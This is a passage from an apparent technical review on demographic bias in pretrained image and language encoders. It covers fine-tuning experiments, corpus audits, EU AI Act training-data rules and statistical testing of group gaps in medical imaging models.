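If labelled data can correct a pretrained model, a developer needs to know whose data to collect. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues took encoders pretrained without labels and fully fine-tuned them on patients under 60, patients aged 60 and over, or both. They measured average precision, which summarises the share of flagged cases that are real across all thresholds. The scores below are for detecting an enlarged heart with the chest X-ray encoder, across all test patients. Those for the model fine-tuned on older patients were calculated from the reported differences.

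| Positive examples | Younger only | Older only | Mixed ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.538 |
| 500 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.654 |

With 100 positive examples, training on older patients gave the best result. With 500, training on younger patients was slightly ahead, and neither single-age set was significantly better than the mixed one. On X-rays the general-purpose encoder had shifted the other way, but for detecting diabetic eye disease, that encoder and an eye-specific one both shifted towards older patients as the number of positive examples increased.

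Always balancing the ages would therefore not have given the best average precision every time, but the evidence for any other rule is thin. At 100 examples, mixed data did worse than either of its components alone. This is odd and may be due to chance in training, because the confidence intervals cover the choice of test patients but not differences between training runs. The researchers also kept the number of healthy patients fixed, so adding positive examples both enlarged the training set and made the disease more common in it.

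Alloula and colleagues offer a way to predict when a group's share of the fine-tuning data will matter. They first trained image and text classifiers with labels, then fine-tuned them on sets in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. In chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned without any older patients did as well on older patients as one fine-tuned only on that group. In skin images, leaving out one source of photographs lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10%.

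A group's share of the first training set did not predict how much it would gain from a larger share of the second. Patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the first set but gained nothing. The distance between groups in the pretrained features predicted the gain better, as the theory suggests. Developers could measure this distance before paying for more labels, but only for groups they can identify in their data.

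### Do four conditions explain the disagreement?

The experiments differ in how much of the model they updated, how many labelled examples of the affected group they used, whether the labelled data had the same imbalance as the pretraining data, and which bias they measured.

| Experiment | Encoder retrained? | Affected group or feature in the labelled data? | Labelled data skewed? | Measure | Did the bias persist? |
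|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, women only | No, and fully | No men | No | Calling men old | Yes, both times |
| Salman and colleagues, both sexes | No | Yes | No | Calling men old | Yes |
| Salman and colleagues, random squares | Fully | Yes | No | Errors caused by squares | No |
| Wang and Russakovsky, eye bags, 1,024 images | Fully | Yes | Yes | False positive gap | Yes |
| Wang and Russakovsky, eye bags, 4,096 images | Fully | Yes | Yes | False positive gap | No more than in the control |
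| Steed and colleagues, identity terms deleted | Fully | No | No mentions | Pattern of false positives | Yes |
| Steed and colleagues, balanced biographies | Fully | Yes | Not in numbers | Pattern of sensitivity | Yes |
| Ramos and colleagues | No, only a connector | Yes | Not controlled | Correlation between models | Not consistently |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, no examples | No | No labelled data | No labelled data | Correlation between occupations | Yes |

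Retraining more of the model helped with the yellow squares, but it is not enough alone. Bias remained after full fine-tuning when the labelled data contained no men or no mentions of gay people. The effect of the corpus's age mix also remained after full fine-tuning in the retinal experiment. The first two conditions work together, since full fine-tuning makes a correction possible but the model needs labelled examples from the group to learn it. The number of examples needed varies by task, with an eightfold difference between earrings and eye bags.

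Skewed labelled data bias the finished model regardless of its pretraining. With enough labelled faces, the gendered and control networks ended up with the same gap. RoBERTa's disparities between occupations hardly changed when researchers removed its pretraining. In such cases, a fairer pretraining corpus would not help unless the labels were also corrected.

Findings on language models conflict partly because studies measure bias differently. A correlation between occupations can stay high while the bias halves, as happened in Llama 3 70B. Different biases may also change at different speeds. After a short period of balanced training, the CLIP models lost their general preference for one gender but kept most of their occupational associations.

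The balanced biographies remain an exception. Steed and colleagues retrained the whole model on many examples from both groups, in equal numbers within each occupation, and the disparities remained. The four conditions explain this only if "skew" includes differences in how people describe women and men in the same job. Also, the networks with deliberately planted biases all learned from labels, so the best evidence for the first two conditions comes from outside self-supervised pretraining. Repeating the eye-bags experiment with two self-supervised encoders, one pretrained on a skewed set of faces and one on a balanced set, would show whether a few thousand labelled images are enough for self-supervised models too.

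## Dataset checks before and during pretraining

Labelled data can correct some of the bias an encoder learns in pretraining, but only if the company that fine-tunes it knows which groups need more examples. The encoder's developer can find this out more easily because it holds the corpus, and it can still change the sources and filters. The table lists six checks in the order a developer could run them.

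| Check | Input | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reference population | Intended uses, census or patient statistics | A target share for each group | Later users serve other people |
| Count groups and their intersections | A random sample with group labels | Shares and numbers of distinct people | Missing or wrong labels, too few people per group |
| Count associations | The same sample, with roles and traits | The rate of each trait inside and outside each group | Traits missing from the list, words that refer to someone else |
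| Compare the corpus before and after every filter | The same sample, with a log of removals | Each group's pass rate at each filter | Label errors that differ between kept and removed items |
| Measure distances between groups | An encoder and a labelled sample | How well the features separate the groups | Distances that have nothing to do with the later task |
| Pretrain small models on alternative mixes | Two or more versions of the corpus | Differences in group gaps or associations | Chance, or results that don't hold for larger models |

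### Targets and counts

The makers of a general encoder rarely know whom it will serve, so they have no single correct demographic mix to aim for. They can compare the corpus with several populations and publish every result. Suppose people over 75 make up 9% of a country's residents and 40% of an eye hospital's patients. If they make up 20% of the corpus, it has more than enough of them for a national screening programme but too few for the hospital.

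Dataset checks should also report the number of distinct people in each group alongside the group's share of the images. A group that makes up one per cent of a billion photographs appears in ten million, which may be plenty unless most of them show the same few thousand celebrities.

Counting one attribute at a time can hide a shortage of people with a particular combination of attributes. For example, a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs could be split evenly by sex and evenly by skin tone but include only 50 photographs of women with darker skin.

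| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Men | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Combining two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups gives 60 intersectional groups, some of them tiny. In a random sample of n records, the count of a group with share p typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about 1/√(np). Measuring a share of 0.1% to within roughly a tenth of its value therefore takes a sample of about 100,000 records. That is a lot to label, but it is only a ten-thousandth of a corpus with a billion items.

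Repeated pages distort the counts because one advertisement copied across many sites can be counted as many people. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates that 3–14% of the text in collections such as Common Crawl appears in nearly identical form in several documents. Counting before and after removing duplicates would show how much of a group's share comes from copies.

### Associations and filters

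Developers sometimes try to prevent association bias by choosing their sources carefully, without measuring the result. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe the training text for a Dutch language model in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. They left out Reddit and most of Common Crawl and chose mainly curated and moderated material, hoping to reduce harmful bias. But the corpus also includes digitised archive works that are at least 100 years old, which may describe women's and men's work in the terms of their time. Counting occupations by gender in each source would show whether the archives undo some of the benefit of this selection.

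Reports of such counts should give ratios as well as differences, and a person should read a sample of the matches to catch pronouns that refer to someone else.

The filter audits described earlier mostly tested reimplemented filters one at a time. A developer can do better by tagging a random sample of pages before the first filter and recording which filter, if any, removes each page. This gives each filter's pass rate on the pages that actually reach it.

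Wrong dialect labels can make a filter look more harmful than it is. When a dialect model mistakes spam for African American Language, as it did in C4, the dialect's pass rate looks low even if the filter keeps every genuine example. To rule this out, people need to check the labels on kept and removed pages separately.

### Distances between groups

Once pretraining has produced an early checkpoint, the developer can test how far apart two groups lie in its features. It takes equal numbers of people from each group, trains a classifier to tell the groups apart, and tests it on new people. If the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the total variation distance between the groups is

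ε = 2a − 1

so 50% accuracy means no distance and 100% means complete separation. A real classifier may fall short of the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit. If it is right 75% of the time, the distance is at least 0.5.

Alloula and colleagues' limit on differences in error rates does not apply during pretraining, because it requires comparing people with the same true label and developers do not have task labels at that stage. The distance they measure between groups therefore also includes differences in disease or occupation.

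The distance between groups' features is also an uncertain guide to accuracy. In the retinal study, the ethnic groups overlapped almost completely on a map of the features, yet accuracy for White patients differed greatly between corpora. An encoder can also separate a group perfectly from the others while giving all its members the same features, as in the PCA example. Measuring the spread within each group would reveal this.

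### Small pretraining runs

Only the last check changes the corpus and observes the effect on a model. The data mixes should match as closely as possible in everything except demographics, and each needs several pretraining runs with different random seeds.

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

σ √(2/n)

Yahia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds on StereoSet. With four runs per mix, the standard error of the difference between two mixes would be 0.57 points, so only a difference of more than about 1.1 points would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 20 runs per mix. That many runs are feasible with models as small as the BabyLMs, but the most promising mixes still need a trial at larger scale.

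### Missing demographic records

Most of these checks require knowing who belongs to which group, which few corpora record. The exceptions are choosing a reference population and some of the small runs. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) note in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that fairness research often assumes access to demographic data that is unavailable for legal, ethical or practical reasons. Their table of medical image collections gives no demographic information for ten of the 20 largest. The other ten record age, eight of them also record sex, and only three record race, all from the United States.

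Demographic records are usually the best source where they exist, but they have gaps. In the London eye corpus, the hospital recorded 9.2% of the photographs as coming from Black patients and another 26.2% as coming from patients whose ethnicity was mixed, other or unreported. In principle, the true share of photographs from Black patients could be anywhere from 9.2% to 35.4%. The upper end is unrealistic because many patients in the second group did give an ethnicity, but the range shows how much uncertainty a large "unknown" category can create. Staff may also have entered a patient's ethnicity without asking.

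Self-description lets people choose their own words, but few website authors state their race or gender, and those who do may write about different things from those who don't. For example, a filter may affect pages by self-described Black engineers differently from pages by Black engineers who never mention race.

Classifiers and name lists can label a whole corpus, but the labels are estimates. A face classifier estimates which demographic group a person appears to belong to, and its accuracy can differ between groups. The gender associated with a name can vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

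No single source of demographic labels is good enough for every check. A sensible approach is to label a large sample with software and compare the labels for a subset with records or self-descriptions, which gives the error rates needed to correct the totals.

### Correcting a classifier's count

Let p be a group's true share, and let s and f be the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate in recognising the group's members. The share that the classifier reports is

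r = p s + (1 − p) f

which rearranges to

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a corpus has a million photographs of people, 50,000 of them from a certain group. A classifier recognises 80% of the group's members and wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. It counts 40,000 members and 47,500 non-members, so it reports the group's share as 8.75% instead of 5%. The estimate is too high because non-members outnumber members 19 to 1, even though the classifier misses members four times as often as it wrongly includes others. Correcting for both error rates recovers the true share: (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05.

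Now suppose that a filter removes half of the group's photographs and nobody else's.

| | True share | Classifier's share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 5.0% | 8.75% | 5.0% |
| After the filter | 2.6% | 6.9% | 2.6% |

The group's share has fallen by almost half, but the classifier's estimate of it has fallen by only about a fifth. This is because most of the people the classifier counts as members of the group are false positives, and the filter kept all of them.

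The correction depends heavily on the estimate of f. If the developer measures it on 2,000 hand-labelled people from outside the group, sampling error alone could put the estimate off by about one percentage point either way. An estimate of 4% would give a corrected share of 6.3%, and an estimate of 6% would give 3.7%. For a group with a share of 1%, the same margin would make the result useless. The error rates must also be measured on the corpus itself, since a classifier that does well on clear portraits may do much worse on web photographs.

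Another method doesn't require the false positive rate. The developer draws one random sample from the people the classifier included in the group and another from those it left out, then has both labelled by hand. In the example, before the filter is applied, about 46% of those included and 1.1% of those left out would be real members. Multiplying each percentage by that part's share of the dataset and adding the results gives 5% again.

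Both methods correct totals but leave individual labels wrong, which matters when measuring associations, such as those between gender and occupation. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of nurses, half of them men. If the classifier labels 20% of the men as women, perhaps because of their uniforms, and makes no other mistakes, it counts 600 women and 400 men. Correcting these counts with its average error rate for all men would not remove the false association between women and nursing. The developer would have to measure the errors separately for nurses and for every other occupation on its list.

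### Objections to labelling people

Labelling a corpus by race, religion or sexual orientation can harm the people it is meant to help. Most of them never agreed to be labelled, and leaked labels could expose them to discrimination. In January 2026, as EU lawmakers considered wider permission to use such data against bias, European data-protection authorities recommended allowing this only where strictly necessary, within clear limits and with strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

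Sampling addresses much of this objection. A developer can estimate each group's share by labeling perhaps 100,000 people, then publish only the totals and delete the labels. Part of the sample could come from volunteers who report their own demographics. Rebalancing the corpus is harder to justify than measuring it, because methods such as M4 need a group label for every example, so a sample is not enough.

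Another objection is that an audit might lend false authority to the demographic labels it uses. Software that sorts faces into "man" and "woman" has no category for non-binary people and misgenders some transgender people. Racial categories differ between countries, and a photograph doesn't show a person's sexual orientation.

Auditors can defend labelling perceived skin tone or gender on the grounds that an image encoder also learns from appearance, so the perceived attribute may be the one that matters for its features. They can state that the labels record perception, include an "unclear" category and report how often human labellers disagree. This defence is reasonable for measuring skin tone in a collection of skin images, but it doesn't justify guessing religion or sexual orientation from a face. For those attributes, auditors should rely on what people say about themselves or leave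 the attribute uncounted. The audit will then miss some groups, including some that filters harm most.

### Documentation standards

Counts help later users only if the developer publishes them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, including whether it identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and how they are distributed. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a similar format developed at Google, with summaries for readers of different backgrounds.

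Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) developed the STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under the 29 recommendations, people who compile a dataset should describe its composition and limitations, and people who use it should examine how those limitations might affect different groups. Missing information counts as a limitation in its own right, which makes the recommendations suitable for corpora that don't record ethnicity.

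All of these standards are voluntary, and many developers ignore them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual short description of a model. Large companies have become less open. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell to about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

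### European law in December 2026

The EU AI Act's rules on training data, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026, do not require developers to count demographic groups in a pretraining corpus.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies from | Demographic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Examination for bias and representative data, with no set counts |
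| Article 4a, sensitive data | Providers and deployers of AI systems, and providers of models | 27 July 2026 | Permission to use such data against bias |
| Article 53(1)(d), public summary | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A description in words |

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) comes closest to requiring providers to count the demographic groups in their data. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to cause discrimination or harm, and take measures against them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A provider would probably need some demographic figures to show this, but the article doesn't prescribe any.

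The rule covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. It takes effect in December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies also lack technical standards for meeting it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

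It is less clear whether Article 10 extends to a pretraining corpus that another company assembled. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and pretraining fits those parameters. But Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet its requirements, so a provider could argue that a balanced fine-tuning set makes up for a skewed corpus. The experiments on fine-tuning support this argument for some tasks and contradict it for others.

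Article 4a removes one legal obstacle to counting demographic groups in a dataset. It lets developers of any AI model process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. It explicitly creates no obligation to do so for models and systems that are not high-risk. Developers don't need this exception to count women or older people, because sex and age are not in the sensitive category, but ordinary data-protection law still applies.

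The conditions favour small, temporary samples. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must keep the sensitive data secure, give no other party access, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It therefore could not share labels for individual people with a company that fine-tunes the model, but it should be able to share totals that identify nobody.

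Of the three rules, only the public summary requires developers to publish anything about a corpus. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists helping other companies assess the diversity of the data among its aims. But it calls for demographic characteristics of the whole training set only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide. The rule therefore gives a developer that has never measured these characteristics no reason to start.

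The template is stricter about pages that a developer collects with its own crawler. The developer must describe their geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics, without the qualifier "readily available", though a few sentences without figures would probably be enough. For a public collection such as a Common Crawl snapshot, the developer need only name it, link to it and explain how it chose any part it used. The summary describes the data after processing, so it would not show which groups the filters had removed. Its section on removing illegal content expressly excludes filters meant to improve a model's abilities.

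Few developers published summaries at first. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them up to 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released new models since the duty began. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

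### What a company that only fine-tunes can learn

A company that adapts a general-purpose model can start with the public summary. It should list the large public datasets, the languages, and the web domains that supplied the most text or images (normally the top 10% by size of content). If the corpus consists mostly of named public datasets, the company can download samples and run the counts itself. It still won't know in what proportions the developer mixed the datasets, because the summary template does not require developers to report them.

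Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also fill in a *Model Documentation Form*. Companies that build on the model receive part of it, including the types of data, the broad kinds of source and a general description of how the developer cleaned the data. The entries on the data's main characteristics, such as geography and language, and on any measures against bias in the training data are more relevant here, but they go only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. The form therefore gives the companies best placed to correct a skew through fine-tuning no automatic right to learn what the developer knows about it.

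Companies that fine-tune a pretrained model can ask its supplier for information about it. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* provides for such requests, and Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a European Commission channel for complaints about inadequate documentation. When the high-risk rules take effect, suppliers of models, including open-source general-purpose models, will also have to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A company could use this agreement to ask for counts of each demographic group in the pretraining data or for help with tests, but the supplier may not have made any counts.

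If a company changes a general-purpose model so much that it becomes the provider of a new one, its own training data summary need only cover the data it added. The summary also names the original model and links to that model's summary if one exists. After several adaptations, the fine-tuning data can therefore be carefully documented while the pretraining corpus is almost undocumented.

Specialised encoders may be exempt from the duty to publish a training-data summary, because one that handles only retinal photographs would probably not count as a general-purpose model. A hospital that wants to adapt such an encoder depends on what its makers choose to publish. Zhou and colleagues published the age, sex and ethnicity figures for both of their corpora, so a hospital can compare those figures with its own patients' before choosing between the encoders.

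## Testing the fine-tuned model for group differences before deployment

A hospital can compare its patients with those in an encoder's training data, but it has to test the fine-tuned model on its own patients to learn how well the model works for them. This test needs labelled cases from every group, which are expensive, so researchers have asked whether a cheaper test of the pretrained model could replace it.

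### Intrinsic scores as a substitute

If an intrinsic bias score predicted group gaps after adaptation, a developer could test an encoder once and skip testing each task separately. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word vectors, an older kind of pretrained feature that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers. They scored the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures, for example, how much closer male words lie to career words than female words do. They strengthened or weakened these associations, froze the vectors and trained a new system on each version. The systems either matched pronouns to occupations or detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

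Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the WEAT score and the gaps between groups across hundreds of systems. The correlation was moderately positive in a few set-ups and absent or negative in most. The researchers advise developers to test the application itself.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two tests had often measured different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT word list was about maths and the arts, while the pronoun task was about occupations. They repeated the experiment with words taken from the downstream test. For pronouns, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists. For hate speech, it stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with the matched words. They still advise against using WEAT as a replacement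 for the downstream test, because vectors with a WEAT score of zero could produce a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on the pronoun task.

Results for language models are similar. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models and found few significant positive correlations between intrinsic bias scores and bias on downstream tasks. To match the two measures more closely, they based the intrinsic score on toxic words instead of unpleasant ones. Its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but for models fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the correlation rose only from −0.12 to 0.04.

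Another intrinsic measure is how easily a classifier can extract gender from the features. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports that this measure correlates well with many downstream measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison using sentences from a different dataset to measure extractability, and found almost no correlation (r² = 0.025). A measure that works only on the task's own data saves little work, because a developer who has that data can usually test the model on the task directly.

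The choice of intrinsic measure matters too. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several intrinsic measures with the bias of five language models after fine-tuning on the occupation task. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with that bias, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly, but five models are too few to rank the measures with confidence.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes in its literature review that prompting studies have found stronger links. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute some of the earlier contradictions to mismatched measures, and they used the same measure before and after prompting. But a model's associations may not affect its decisions, even when its weights are unchanged. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight recent language models Chilean surnames and had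 them estimate each person's social status. Seven models associated upper-class surnames with high status significantly more than common surnames. The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. For five models, the surname's effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20, but with so few models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been significant.

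Intrinsic scores can therefore suggest which stereotypes to look for, but a low score is no reason to skip the downstream test.

### Equal ranking with unequal errors

A downstream test should measure both how well the model ranks each group's cases and what errors it makes at the threshold the users will apply. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 0.4 in group B. Sick patients score 1.5 higher on average in both groups, with the same spread. The difference between a random sick patient's score and a random healthy one's then has mean 1.5 and standard deviation √2, so in both groups

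AUROC = Φ(1.5 / √2) = 0.86

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At a threshold t, a group whose healthy patients average m has

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − m)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(t − m − 1.5)

The table adds a group C, whose healthy patients average 0 but whose sick patients score only 1.0 higher.

| Group | Threshold | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
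|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.86 | 16% | 69% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.86 | 27% | 82% |
| B | 1.4 | 0.86 | 16% | 69% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.76 | 16% | 50% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.76 | 31% | 69% |

At the shared threshold of 1.0, group B gets more false positives than group A but fewer missed diagnoses. An auditor would therefore think the model disadvantaged B after checking only false positives, or A after checking only missed diagnoses. Raising B's threshold to 1.4 removes both differences.

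No threshold gives group C both the sensitivity and the false positive rate that group A has. A threshold that matches A's false positive rate misses half of C's sick patients, and one that matches A's sensitivity nearly doubles the false alarms.

### Race, sex and age gaps within hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues looked for these two patterns in 133 models. Each was a linear probe on the frozen features of one of 13 public encoders. The 117 chest X-ray models covered 13 findings, and the other 16 detected skin cancer or glaucoma. The data were 702,206 images from ten collections. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set.

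They defined the group gap as the highest group's value minus the lowest group's. Chance alone makes this gap larger than zero, so they estimated how large it would be if the model worked equally well for every group. They resampled the patients with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all the images of each patient drawn. In each resample, they subtracted each group's original value from its new one, so that any remaining gap was due to sampling.

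Sampling patients instead of images made a large difference, because several X-rays of one person carry less information than the same number of X-rays from different people. Lotfinia and colleagues checked this by shuffling the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated images as independent still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, while the test that sampled patients found one 5% of the time, as expected.

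Mixing hospitals could also create a gap between groups. When patients were pooled, the AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models, but it differed in none when the two hospitals that recorded race were analyzed separately. All the Hispanic patients and three-quarters of the Black patients came from the Boston hospital, while most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. The pooled comparison of race groups was therefore partly a comparison of hospitals.

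In many of the models, false positive rates differed by race within both hospitals, in a pattern that resembled that of groups A and B. In Boston, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' negative X-rays and 28% of White patients'. It detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' positive X-rays and 70% of White patients'. The differences in sensitivity are less certain, because no race gap in sensitivity was significant in either hospital as a whole.

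These models were all probes, but Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found the same pattern in a network they fine-tuned on the Boston X-rays. For the label "no finding", the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups, but the AUROC did not. This result comes from only one model and one label.

Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so changing thresholds would not be enough to close the age gaps. Sex gaps in AUROC were rare. Eight of the 54 models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested at a Spanish hospital had one, and seven of these eight detected an enlarged heart more accurately in women. The AUROC also differed by type of health insurance in 59 models, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age. People aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays from Medicare patients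 but 28% of those from Medicaid patients.

The models may have ranked patients less accurately in some racial groups than in others, even though the race gap in AUROC was not significant. In Boston, the typical gap was 0.060, but it would have had to reach about 0.082 to be significant. At Stanford, the typical gap was 0.034 and the threshold was 0.065. Lotfinia and colleagues added noise to one group's scores to test how often they could detect a real gap. They detected a gap of about 0.04 in 25% of tests and one of about 0.08 in 64%. The test could therefore miss a gap of 0.05, which could matter to patients.

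### Pretraining on race-balanced X-rays

To find out whether pretraining affects these gaps, Lotfinia and colleagues trained another 299 probes. Most used one of 22 encoders that the team had pretrained on the Boston X-rays, and the rest used a network with random weights. Some encoders learned by matching altered copies of an X-ray, some by matching X-rays with their written reports, and some from labels. The team pretrained six of the 22 on a subset with equal numbers of X-rays from five race categories.

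None of the 299 models had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital. The table gives the race gap in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals.

| Pretraining data | Models with a significant gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix of X-rays | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| Race-balanced X-rays | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Original mix, demographic terms removed from reports | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
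| Original mix, race, sex and age added to reports | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| None (random weights) | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

Balancing the races did not consistently reduce the gap. In 78 pairwise comparisons of models, the gap changed significantly in 15, growing in seven and shrinking in eight. The network with random weights had no pretraining, but its gap was about as large as the others. Such a gap can therefore arise without pretraining, and could also come from the labelled data, the way staff take X-rays or real differences between the patients.

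The training objective had a clearer effect than the race mix. Lotfinia and colleagues compared encoders trained with reports to the others and found 54 significant differences in the false positive gap. The encoder trained with reports had the smaller gap in 51 of them. The choice of encoder can therefore change the size of a gap, even if it does not remove it. However, these paired comparisons pooled the hospitals, so part of each gap may reflect differences between hospitals.

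The race-balanced runs are a weak test of whether a corpus's demographics matter. The smallest category had only 5,576 X-rays, so the balanced subset held 27,880 images, compared with 180,300 in the full set. The encoders made the same number of passes through either set, so the balanced ones had about 15% as many training steps. Any benefit of balance might have been offset by the effect of less training. Pretraining on a random subset of the same size would separate the two effects.

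All 22 encoders started from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, so they already had useful features before training on X-rays. The race mix of the X-rays could change only what they learned afterwards. The probes left the features frozen, so the experiment does not show what full fine-tuning would do. The test often misses AUROC gaps of 0.05, so it could also have missed a modest improvement from balancing.

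### A chest X-ray model used without fine-tuning

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which was trained to match the Boston X-rays with their reports. They used it zero-shot, with one threshold per finding and candidate labels such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia."

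They focused on underdiagnosis, in which the model calls a sick patient healthy (a false positive for the label "no finding"). Underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, as in groups A and B, so at least some of the difference may come from the shared threshold. Comparing the AUROC of each group would show whether the model also ranks patients less accurately in some groups.

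On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was at least as accurate as three radiologists for three findings, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this comparison. A rank test on 666 X-rays cannot produce a value that small, so they probably applied the test to their 1,000 random resamples of the data. More resamples would make such a p-value even smaller, even with no new patients. They also averaged the three radiologists' results, which reduces random variation in the radiologists' gaps but not in the model's.

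CheXzero's gaps do not seem to come from learning without labels. Yang and colleagues compared it with a model of similar accuracy trained on labelled X-rays. CheXzero had smaller gaps for every attribute and task on the Boston test images, but the labelled model generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections.

Some of the largest gaps occur for rare findings. In Spanish X-rays, the largest sex gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules, which appeared in 102 images. For tracheostomy tubes, which appeared in 163 images, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 100 points. The model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other, which can easily happen if one group has only a few cases.

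### How many cases a group needs

If a model's sensitivity in a group is s and the test includes n positive cases from that group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 √(s(1 − s) / n)

With a sensitivity of 80% and 50 positive cases, the margin is 11 percentage points either way. The table shows how it shrinks as the number of cases grows. The last column gives the average gap to expect between the best and worst of four groups if the model worked equally well for all of them.

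| Positive cases per group | Margin for one group | Margin for the difference between two groups | Average gap by chance among four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| 250 | 5 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) emphasise in *KAISEN*. If 5% of patients have the disease and a group makes up 10% of the test set, the test needs about 10,000 patients to include 50 positive cases from that group. Real audits often have fewer positive cases. In one comparison of two racial groups, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculates sensitivity from 43 hospital readmissions among 38 patients in one group and 31 among 24 patients in the other.

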